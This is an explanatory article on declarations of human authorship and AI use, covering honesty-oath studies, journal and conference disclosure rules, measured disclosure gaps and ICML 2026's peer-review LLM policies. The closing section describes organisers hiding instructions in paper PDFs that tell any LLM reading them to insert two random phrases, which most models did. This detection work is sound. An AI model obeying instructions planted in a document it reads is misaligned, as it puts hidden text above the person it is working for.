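# Self-attestation of human authorship and AI writing assistance

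## What does a declaration of authorship claim, and what is it for?

A declaration of authorship is a statement that a person signs, or ticks on a form, about a text they submit. Universities collect such statements with theses, medical journals with manuscripts, and courts with filings and witness evidence. Many of these statements now also cover help from large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT.

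Suppose a student drafts an essay herself, pastes it into ChatGPT to improve the English, accepts most of the changes and reads the result through before submitting it. The declaration she signs might say "I wrote this myself", "I used AI only to correct the language", or "I have checked this and take responsibility for it". These are different claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

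"I wrote this myself" is an origin claim, meaning that a person, not an AI system, produced the words. "I used AI only to correct the language" is a disclosure claim, meaning that the signer has fully and accurately reported any AI use. "I have checked this and answer for it" is a responsibility claim, meaning that the signer has gone over the text and will answer for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. A student who had ChatGPT write a whole essay, admitted it and verified every line could honestly make the disclosure and responsibility claims, but not the origin claim. A student who wrote every word unaided but never reread the essay could honestly make only the origin claim.

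Universities often combine these claims under one signature. The University of Zurich's *Declaration of independence* requires the student to confirm that they prepared the work "independently", used no aids (ChatGPT included) other than those declared, and take full responsibility for the text even where AI helped. ETH Zurich's form, reproduced in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), a work on game theory, offers two options: the student used no generative AI, or used it as an authorised aid in consultation with the supervisor. Both options begin by declaring that the student "authored the work in question independently", so the claim about origin is the same whether or not the student used AI.

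The University of Cambridge's *Template declaration of the use of generative artificial intelligence* asks for little more than disclosure, with rows for the tool, the prompt, the purpose and what the student did with the output. Some editors ask for different claims in different genres. According to *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a report on the rheumatology news site RheumNow, the medical journal JAMA now wants opinion pieces and letters to come from people, and requires authors to disclose AI use in other articles where appropriate.

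### Five jobs for one signature

A signed declaration can remind the signer of a rule, inform the reader, settle who is responsible, and provide evidence in a later dispute. It can also mean that a signer who breaks the rule has lied, which an institution can punish separately.

To test oaths as reminders to be honest, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earn money in an online game and then report their earnings for tax. Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. As Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, players could lie without any repercussions. The most effective oath named the exact act, reporting income from the task, while pledges about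 character such as "I am an honest person" had no effect. This may not carry over from a tax game to coursework, but if it does, "I did not use AI to write any sentence of this essay" should work better than a general promise of integrity. Oaths also worked slightly better right before the act, but a student who signs on submission has already written the essay, so the reminder can then only improve the honesty of the declaration.

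Moving the signature to the top of a form does not reduce dishonesty. A well-known 2012 paper had reported that people cheat less when they sign at the top rather than the bottom. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, several of whom had written the 2012 paper, ran six larger studies with 5,794 participants and found no such effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, as a co-author records on Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, a page where researchers account for the data behind joint papers.

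The details of how AI was used inform a reader more than the signature does. Many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026), which added a section on AI to them in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper. A reader can then look more closely at the parts where AI was used. But Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to a computer science conference, so a reader learns very little from it about any one of those papers.

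In 2013, the ICMJE made agreement to be accountable for the whole work a condition of authorship. *The New ICMJE Recommendations* (Rosenberg, Bauchner and colleagues, 2013) explains that authors facing misconduct inquiries had been denying responsibility with replies along the lines of "I didn't participate in that part of the study". The committee bans naming chatbots as authors on the same principle, since a chatbot cannot be responsible for anything.

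A declaration can also protect the person who signs it. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that authors disclose their AI use before any dispute starts, so a disclosure can serve as evidence of the actual use if a detector (software that estimates from the wording alone whether an AI wrote a text) wrongly flags the paper. A declaration can also count against a signer who later claims not to have known the rule.

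Finally, a declaration makes it possible to punish the lie itself. An editor who would have accepted AI polishing can still act against an author who hid it, because under the ICMJE's recommendations nondisclosure may itself amount to misconduct. English civil procedure goes further. A witness signs the words "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true", from the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 22*, and acknowledges that a false statement made without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. This threat dates back at least to *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), under which only the Attorney General, or someone with the court's permission, could bring such proceedings.

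These purposes differ in how much they depend on anyone being able to check the statement. The reminder needs no check because it works on the signer alone, and the tax game carried no penalty. An editor who finds an invented reference can also hold the signer responsible without knowing whether a person or a chatbot invented it. Informing readers is harder without a check, because honest and dishonest signers write the same sentence and readers have only their word. Punishing a lie depends on checking the most, because somebody has to prove that the statement is false and, in an English court, that the signer did not honestly believe it. That is hard to do with a phrase as loose as "I wrote this myself". As evidence, a declaration by itself proves what the signer stated and when, but it proves little about how the text was written unless drafts or logs support it.

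### Signatures before language models

Students were signing declarations about the origin of their work long before ChatGPT. These cover sheets were aimed at copying, reusing earlier work and getting help from others, and their wording still reflects those concerns. At Zurich, students still declare that they have referenced all passages taken "verbatim or in spirit" from other writings and have not submitted the work for another examination. At ETH, students who choose the no-AI option declare that no one helped them to author the work.

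The forerunner of the present rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) dates from 1979, and the committee's *Guidelines on authorship* appeared in the British Medical Journal in 1985. Under the present criteria, in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the work or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. So a scientist who never wrote a sentence of the paper can be its author if they reviewed it critically and met the other conditions. People who only gave writing assistance or edited the language belong in the acknowledgments. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* mentions specialty writers, often paid, who frame and help to analyse research for journals, and acknowledges that the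 ICMJE criteria are not always practical.

The meaning of a lawyer's signature on a pleading changed over several centuries. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains that in English equity courts at the time of Thomas More, counsel's signature certified only that a pleading had the proper form, and it guaranteed lawyers some business. In the nineteenth century, the American judge Joseph Story read more into the signature. According to a 1985 law review note, *Reasonable Inquiry Under Rule 11*, his reading went beyond the historical sources he cited but became accepted. An 1842 rule for the federal courts made the signature an affirmation that there was "good ground" for the pleading. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure adopted that standard in 1938, with sanctions only for wilful violations. A 1983 amendment replaced good faith with a duty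 of "reasonable inquiry" into fact and law.

A lawyer today cannot delegate that duty. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the signer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". That can be true even if a junior colleague typed every word. Rule 11 applies awkwardly to legal ghostwriting, in which a lawyer anonymously prepares papers for a litigant without a lawyer, who then presents them to the court as their own. The person whose judgment shaped the filing does not sign it.

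The wording of the witness's statement of truth likewise covers belief in the facts, not who drafted the statement. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 22*, a court may refuse to admit a witness statement that its maker has not verified. So medical editors and courts, who had long dealt with texts that several people had worked on, mainly asked for someone to take responsibility for the text. But schools asked who wrote it, because an essay is supposed to show what the student can do.

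Falsely claiming authorship used to take more effort or carry more risk. Copying was easy, but a suspicious teacher could find the original. Ghostwritten work had no original to find, but the student had to find a ghostwriter, pay, wait for delivery and trust a stranger who could reveal the secret. An LLM produces new wording in seconds for little or no money, and involves no accomplice who could reveal it. A second change gets less attention. Hiring a ghostwriter was a deliberate act, but a writer using an LLM can move gradually from correction to composition in one sitting, and may sincerely not know whether "I wrote this myself" is still true.

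### From spelling correction to full generation

Software's role in writing ranges from correcting spelling and punctuation to generating a whole text that a person prompts for and submits unchanged. In between, with increasing machine involvement, are AI-polished text, which a person drafts and an LLM edits; translation, where the person supplies every idea and the machine supplies every word of the final version; and text that an LLM drafts and a person polishes. *Humanly* (2026), a paper on a writing tool that logs each step, treats authenticity as a match between a document's production history and the claims its writer makes about it. This sensible definition shows the problem with the origin claim, which has to represent that whole history with a single yes or no.

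The way a text is actually written is also often messier than a line from left to right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, describes a loop of human question, AI response, human judgment, AI criticism and human revision, repeated until a manuscript emerges. Its author discloses consulting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro and accepts accountability for claims, sources and errors. Both statements make sense, but it is much less clear what "I wrote this myself" would mean for a text produced this way.

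Institutions differ on whether students must declare minor help from AI. Under Ruhr University Bochum's *Statement of Originality*, a student must list AI software used even to improve spelling, grammar or punctuation, with the date, the scope and the prompts. Under the University of Eastern Piedmont's *Disclosure statement*, medical students in Italy don't have to mention basic tools for translation, grammar or spelling. The student who polished an essay with ChatGPT would have to declare it in Bochum, but in Piedmont that depends on whether ChatGPT is a "basic tool", which the form leaves unclear.

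Researchers also disagree about when AI use should be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi had 109 computer scientists rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary). Respondents put editing a paper for readability in the "rarely" band. Translating a paper averaged 3.31, while drafting parts of one averaged just under 3. This difference suggests that respondents did not care mainly about who produced the words. They also rated disclosure about half a point more necessary when the human did little, and a little under half a point less necessary when the human supervised closely. Opinions varied widely within each category.

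The trouble can be put exactly. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, label each token (a word or piece of a word) by its history as human, AI or mixed, where mixed covers things like a human sentence that an AI corrected. For any stretch of text they then compute

AI ratio = (number of tokens labelled AI) ÷ (total number of tokens)

and count the stretch as AI-written if the ratio reaches a threshold τ. Take an essay of 1,000 tokens, 150 of them from an LLM. Its ratio is 0.15. With τ at 0.1 the essay is AI-written, and with τ at 0.5 it is human. Nothing about the essay has changed. Dycke and colleagues observe that researchers who build detectors often leave the threshold unstated.

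The answer also depends on the unit. If those 150 tokens form six complete sentences, a sentence-by-sentence test flags the six and clears the rest. A test of intent is based on the prompts instead, so "fix my grammar" might pass where "write my conclusion" fails. Polishing is the hardest case. In the current formula, mixed tokens do not count towards the ratio, so an essay that an LLM corrected throughout could score zero. If the reworded phrases are labelled as AI instead, the same essay might score above one half. Both labellings are defensible, but "I wrote this myself" is true only under the first.

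Detectors do not settle where AI assistance ends and AI writing begins. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the detector Pangram rated none of the reviews edited with Grammarly as AI-written, compared with 2.42% of those an LLM had polished to follow the reviewer's own style.

Some schemes replace the yes-or-no claim about a text's origin with a more detailed disclosure of AI use. The University of Göttingen's *Declaration on the Use of AI* has separate boxes for eight uses, from brainstorming to generating the submitted text, and one for no use. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) goes further, using codes such as F4 G4 E2 I4 C2 T2 to grade restructuring, generation, human review, ideas, human control and traceability separately, for a whole document or a single paragraph. These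 schemes require signers to remember more about how they used AI, and they don't make false answers easier to detect.

The question matters more now that AI help with writing is common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors over a sample of 5.1 million web pages. After correcting for the detectors' errors, they estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words that LLMs favour, such as "delves", through 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They projected each word's 2018–2022 trend forward and attributed any excess to LLMs. They estimated that 89% of papers in December 2025 had some LLM-assisted writing.

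That figure assumes that scientists' own vocabulary would have kept to its old trend, but people may by now be picking up words that are common in AI output. It also does not distinguish an abstract polished with AI from a discussion section generated by it. But if "I wrote this myself" means that no AI system touched the wording, only about one in ten of those papers could truthfully have carried that declaration.

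## Do authors of scientific papers declare their use of AI?

Most authors do not declare using AI, although most leading journals now ask them to. When two large groups of medical journals asked every submitting author whether they had used AI, fewer than one in ten said yes. Statements about AI use are mostly even rarer in published papers. Computer science is the exception, with 64% of the papers submitted to one large 2026 conference including a statement.

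Journals seldom ask scientists to declare that they wrote a paper without AI. They ask them to disclose any AI use and take responsibility for the paper. If Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak are right that 89% of biomedical papers had some LLM help by the end of 2025, most of those authors broke no rule by getting the help, but any who were required to disclose it and didn't would have broken one.

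### What the rules ask for

Section V of the ICMJE's recommendations, a new section on AI, gives medical journals a common starting point for their disclosure policies. Under its opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should name the tool and say what they used it for. Under the ICMJE's rules for authors, this disclosure should appear in both the cover letter and the paper. The rules also cover image generators, and authors should be able to say that neither the text nor the images contain plagiarism. Section V doesn't exempt small amounts of AI help from disclosure, and it leaves each journal to write its own policy along these lines.

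The JAMA Network's guidance of August 2026 is much more specific. According to RheumNow, authors must disclose AI help with preparing the manuscript, translating it or searching the literature in the acknowledgments, and AI used in the research itself in the methods section. An AI-made chart needs a note in its legend. Authors must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it, and must confirm that they take full responsibility for the result. They may check grammar and spelling with AI without mentioning it, but they may not use AI to generate or format references. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from a publishing standards body, quotes the editors as saying that authors are also responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including the parts written without AI.

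Other publishers ask for less, or ask for disclosure in a different place. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to disclose AI use in the manuscript, and the published article must include a statement of which elements AI generated. Elsevier, the largest publisher in engineering, asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be transparent, according to its own magazine, Physics World. Several publishers are still changing their rules. Oxford University Press revised its guidelines in September 2026, after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use (*Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). PLOS Medicine (2026) set out its publisher's updated policies in an editorial on 2 December.

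*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the best census of these policies. It covers 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citations, with policies collected in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy. Most journals that require disclosure ask for it in the paper itself, for instance in the methods or acknowledgments, and only a few collect it through the submission system or cover letter.

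Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading venues had AI disclosure rules. Twenty-one of the 35 rely on the Association for Computing Machinery's policy, which requires authors to fully disclose AI-generated content, suggests doing so in the acknowledgments, and advises disclosure when in doubt. The Association for Computational Linguistics bases its disclosure requirement on how novel the generated text or ideas are. AAAI and the IEEE tell authors to disclose any AI use but give little guidance on when or where. None of the four societies specifies which details a disclosure should contain.

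### What authors told medical journals

Since August 2023, authors who submit to a JAMA Network journal have had to answer a question about their use of AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of these journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2,257 of them, or 2.7%. The share rose from 1.6% in the first month to 4.2% in the last. Half of those who declared AI use said they used it for language and editing, and only 8.2% mentioned generating or drafting content.

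Perlis's group later extended the count to more than 105,000 manuscripts, up to October 2025. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a news report on the result, gives the overall share of manuscripts declaring AI use as 3.3%, rising to 5.97% by the end of the period. In both counts, authors were more likely to declare AI use in opinion pieces and letters to the editor than in research articles. The network no longer lets authors draft opinion pieces or letters with AI. Declaring it there now means admitting to breaking a rule, which gives authors a reason not to.

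BMJ Group made a similar question compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 research papers submitted to 49 of its journals between April and November that year. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%), and the monthly share rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October. Of the authors who declared AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing and 7.5% to translate. Almost a third did not name the tool, although BMJ Group asks authors to describe their use.

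Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use is "absolutely underreported", and that editors have to trust authors on this as they do on other disclosures. He is probably right, but surveys alone cannot show by how much. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) compares its 5.7% disclosure rate with earlier surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. But the survey questions were about a person's work in general, while the disclosure form covers one manuscript. A scientist who used ChatGPT on one of her last five papers can truthfully answer yes to the survey and no on four of the forms. People who use AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

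### What published papers disclose

He and Bu also estimated how much AI-written text there was in 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their statistical method finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best accounts for the words in a whole batch of abstracts. The estimate rose steeply from 2023 on, and its monthly growth rate did not differ significantly between journals with an AI policy and journals without one. Three other ways of measuring AI text gave similar trends, as did a check on full papers.

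Of the 3,585 policies, 3,556 permit AI on condition that authors declare it. Such a rule gives nobody a reason to stop using AI, so equal growth is very weak evidence of whether authors obey it, even though the paper's title says the policies failed. He and Bu also suggest that the real purpose of these policies may be to regulate AI use, since preventing it is neither practical nor necessary. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers they counted under a policy may have come out before it existed.

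He and Bu also tested compliance more directly by counting disclosures. Among 75,172 full papers published since 2023, they found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI help with the writing in the methods or acknowledgments. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they put the ratio of AI text to disclosure at about 40 to 1, which implies that AI accounted for roughly 17% of the text (40 × 0.43%). They then describe this more loosely as 40 papers with signs of AI for each one that discloses, but a share of text is not the same as a share of papers. If many authors each used a little AI, the share of papers involved would be higher than 17%.

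*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, November 2026) found considerably more disclosure in engineering journals. Cokyasar drew a random sample of 12,866 full articles from 250 journals and weighted it to match everything those journals had published. He counted only statements that an AI tool had worked on the text, not mere discussion of language models, and read each stored document that his search had flagged. No articles from 2015 to 2022 had such a statement, and only one from 2023 did. The share was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Over the same period, 31 words that LLMs favour, such as "underscore" and "intricate", became nearly twice as common in the body of the articles as they had been before ChatGPT.

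Four in five of the 2025 statements came from Elsevier journals. Elsevier had statements in 7.0% of its articles, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and at the IEEE, and none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Chemists who write for the last two are unlikely to use AI so much less than engineers who write for Elsevier. Cokyasar attributes the gap to Elsevier asking for a separate declaration, so the figures largely reflect which publishers ask for one. This may also explain part of why his results differ from those of He and Bu, whose copies came mostly from open-access publishers and so included fewer Elsevier articles. He and Bu could also have missed declarations under a separate heading, because they counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments.

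### Cancer journals, where a detector checked

The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors who submit manuscripts to its journals to disclose AI use. Two of its staff, Evanko and Di Natale, compared these disclosures with the results of an AI detector, Pangram. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, they tested the abstracts and methods sections of manuscripts sent to ten journals from 2021 to 2024. Pangram flagged 40 (0.22%) of the 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of those 40 must be false alarms. In 2024, it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) and 10% of the methods sections. According to Nature, as quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, less than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI.

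In the association's fuller comparison, for January to June 2025, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts (about 2,580), while authors declared AI use in only 9% of all submissions (about 650). Even if all 650 were among the flagged manuscripts, about 1,930 flagged manuscripts, or three quarters, had no declaration. The share is higher if Pangram classified any of the 650 abstracts as human-written.

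According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026), nearly half of journal authors in Oxford University Press's survey do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. They admitted this in a questionnaire, with no manuscript at stake. Their reasons range from fear of stigma to confusion about the rules, and they matter for any attempt to increase disclosure.

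### Conferences where most authors say something

Mohapatra and Pruthi studied two conferences with an established disclosure policy. ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, encouraged authors to put an AI statement in a separate section of the paper. EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, let them put it in either the main text or an author checklist. Mohapatra and Pruthi used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify the statements, after checking its output against human readers on 100 papers. It found statements in 12,577 of 19,525 ICLR submissions (64%) and 1,290 of 3,216 accepted EMNLP papers (40%).

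Nearly all of these statements disclose some use of AI. Editing the paper appears in 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones, and writing or editing code is the next most common use. Only about 2% mention generating synthetic data, which the researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey rated as the use that most needs disclosing. Few authors may generate data this way, or they may disclose editing more readily than other uses, but the statements alone can't show which. Almost half of the ICLR statements also list what the authors did *not* use AI for, such as ideas or experiments, though the survey's respondents thought this information was the least necessary to include.

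In the survey, 71% of respondents expected a statement on AI use to say that the authors answer for the work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did. The authors may have thought that putting their names on a paper already implied it. A sentence accepting responsibility can also be boilerplate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical passage in 95 ICLR submissions, and it ends with the authors taking "full responsibility" for everything, including what the LLM polished.

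Mohapatra and Pruthi checked whether the repetition came from one group of authors submitting many papers, and it did not. Pangram classed the passage as AI-generated. It may have spread through a shared template, and official guidance also makes copying easy. The Association for Computing Machinery offers a model sentence for authors to adapt, and AAFP's *AI Best Practices*, written for authors in family medicine, supplies sample statements for different uses. The passage may describe some of the 95 papers exactly, since authors mostly use AI for editing. But an author who pastes in a ready-made paragraph may not have thought about which parts are true.

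### Why the percentages do not line up

The share of authors who declare AI use ranges from 0.1% to 64% across these studies. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

| Study | Texts | Where authors declared | Share declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.1% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network journals, 2023–2025 | Required question | 2.7% |
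| Cokyasar | Sample of engineering articles published in 2025 | Anywhere but the reference list | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 manuscripts submitted to BMJ Group, 2024 | Required question | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Main text or checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Separate section of the paper | 64% |

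AI use, declared or not, is less common in published papers than in submitted manuscripts. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to include a declaration of AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. At the cancer journals, editors were more likely to reject a manuscript before review if it contained text flagged as AI-generated. Publication also takes months, so a paper from early 2025 may reflect habits from early 2024. While AI use is rising quickly, this delay alone lowers the figures for published papers.

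A required question on a form also differs from an invitation to write something in the acknowledgments. An author who wrongly answers no makes a false statement, but when an author leaves the acknowledgments blank, a reader cannot tell whether they used no AI, did not know the rule or decided to hide it. Asking everyone is evidently not enough to get as many declarations as ICLR, where the share declaring AI use was more than ten times that at BMJ Group, even though only BMJ Group had a form. The two also differ in year (BMJ Group's manuscripts date from 2024) and in field, as machine learning researchers build these tools and see little shame in using them.

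Rules also differ on what authors must declare. The JAMA Network exempts grammar and spelling checks, and IOP only encourages disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale could not tell whether an abstract that Pangram flagged had been generated, translated or edited. Some flagged authors at any journal may therefore not have been required to declare their AI use, so estimates of AI use don't measure how many authors broke the rules.

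Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the method. Richard She of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) ran Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles, and it classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of those from 2025 (NTU, *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?*, 2026). Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 89%, which is based on word frequencies, is about seven times as high. Both figures can be roughly right, because a light AI edit can add a few words that AI models overuse without making any passage read as AI-written. But with a declaration rate of about 4%, the gap between use and declaration is about 8 percentage points by She's estimate and 85 by Holzwarth and colleagues'.

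### Working out one disclosure gap

The disclosure gap is the difference between the share of texts estimated to involve AI and the share whose authors say so:

disclosure gap = estimated AI share − declared AI share

Comparing detected with declared AI use is cleanest when both shares come from the same papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both in 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. They used a commercial detector, Originality.AI, to judge whether more than 10% of each article's main text was AI-generated. They also searched the acknowledgments for the names of LLMs, read the matches, and kept only those where the authors had used the LLM to draft or edit the text.

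The detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles (2.7%). Fifteen articles (0.2%) disclosed LLM help with the writing, so the disclosure gap is 2.5 percentage points.

That subtraction slightly understates the number of flagged articles with no disclosure, because only six articles were in both groups. The detector flagged 189 articles (2.6% of the total) whose authors disclosed nothing, and did not flag nine whose authors disclosed LLM help. Of the 195 flagged articles, 3.1% had a disclosure.

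The estimated share could be too high, because the detector wrongly flags some human-written articles, or too low, because it misses some LLM-assisted ones. In the months before generative AI became popular, Originality.AI flagged between 0% and 2.2% of this journal's articles, and Wolfrath and colleagues think most of those flags were mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2.2% of human-written articles throughout, around 160 of the 195 flags would be false, and the gap would shrink to about 0.3 points. The detector also flagged only six of the 15 articles with disclosed LLM help, perhaps because the other nine had less than 10% AI text. If it caught just 40% of all LLM-assisted articles and raised no false alarms, the true number would be near 490, and the gap would be 6.5 points. Wolfrath and colleagues sensibly declined to recalibrate on so few cases, and these two figures only show how much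 the estimate could change.

False positives cannot explain the recent part of the trend. The share of flagged articles grew from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025, and a false positive rate of 2.2% would account for only about a fifth of the flags that month. Calculating the gap over the whole period hides this, because it includes many articles from 2022, when almost none used AI.

Authors declared AI use on the submission form for 4.1% of the manuscripts they sent to JAMA Network Open between September 2023 and May 2025, but Wolfrath and colleagues found declarations in the acknowledgments of only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. Wolfrath and colleagues started counting 20 months before the question was added to the form, and they left out uses other than writing, such as help with code. Editors also rejected many of the manuscripts with declarations. Still, a twentyfold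 difference suggests that some declarations made to editors are missing from the published articles.

None of this identifies an author who broke a rule. He and Bu's method gives an estimate for a batch of papers, not for any single paper, and Cokyasar notes the same limit in his word counts. Wolfrath and colleagues list 189 articles, but an editor checking them would find some false alarms, some authors who had only translated their own text, and some who had an LLM write whole paragraphs without declaring it. The flag is the same in each case, so the editor would have to ask the authors.

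## What happened when peer reviewers agreed not to use AI and were checked?

Many reviewers used AI anyway, but fewer than would have without the agreement. The best evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where thousands of reviewers agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers chose some of them at random and ran a hidden check on the reviews, which caught 506 people. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM.

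Peer reviewers are researchers who read submitted papers and advise on whether to accept them. ICML received 24,661 papers for 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. Each paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves to review other papers, and the organisers call these people reciprocal reviewers. Many reviewers therefore had a paper of their own that the organisers could reject as a penalty.

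### Two policies, and who worked under which

ICML banned all LLM use by reviewers in 2025. Before setting the 2026 rules, the organisers surveyed past reviewers, and 74 of the 500 people they asked about a total ban replied. About 40% of them strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing some use of LLMs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers decided to run both policies side by side. They also asked whether people who wanted to use LLMs would obey a ban, and concluded that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They warned readers to take these answers "with a giant grain of salt".

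ICML's Policy A barred reviewers from using LLMs at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search or a spelling checker. This is stricter than requiring reviewers to attest "I wrote this myself", because a reviewer who asked ChatGPT to explain a theorem and then wrote the review unaided could truthfully claim to have written it but would still have broken Policy A. Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, suggest points or questions, or draft the review. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews.

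Authors could require Policy A for their paper, and they did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban (Policy A), 33.9% preferred Policy B and 49.9% were happy with either. Several of the organisers co-wrote the study, so they were partly evaluating their own rules.

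Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, rightly stress that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under the ban (Policy A), but most people under the ban had accepted it without asking for it. It covered about 63% of all reviewers, or roughly 11,300 people, and only 2,726 of them had asked for it. Most of the rest had said that either policy was fine. Some of them may have had little choice, because anyone whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to review under it. Another 486 joined late and had to follow the ban without being asked what they preferred.

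ICML's review form also required each reviewer to confirm having "strictly followed the actual policy assigned to me" and to acknowledge that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers. The statement did not directly mention LLM use under Policy A, but referred reviewers to the policy shown on another screen. In Zickfeld and colleagues' tax game, the most effective oath named the exact act, so "I used no LLM for this review" might have worked better. The organisers did put a reminder of the policy on every paper they assigned.

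The experiment had two random parts, both within the preferences that people had stated:

- The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B and moved a random 10% of them (1,686) to the ban. This tests whether a paper fares differently when all its reviewers are under the ban.
- Among reviewers who were happy with either policy, and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B, they put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under Policy B at random. This tests whether the undertaking changes what a reviewer does.

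### How the organisers checked

The organisers hid instructions in each PDF they sent to reviewers, telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A review containing both phrases had almost certainly passed through an LLM that had been given the paper.

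The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. A detector can mistake an honest reviewer with an unusual style for an LLM, but in this test the chance of a false match depends on a random draw that the organisers control, not on how people write. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53 of them. Someone also read every flagged review to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer mentioning the hidden instructions.

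The check detects a breach only when a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM and puts its output into the review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80% of the time.

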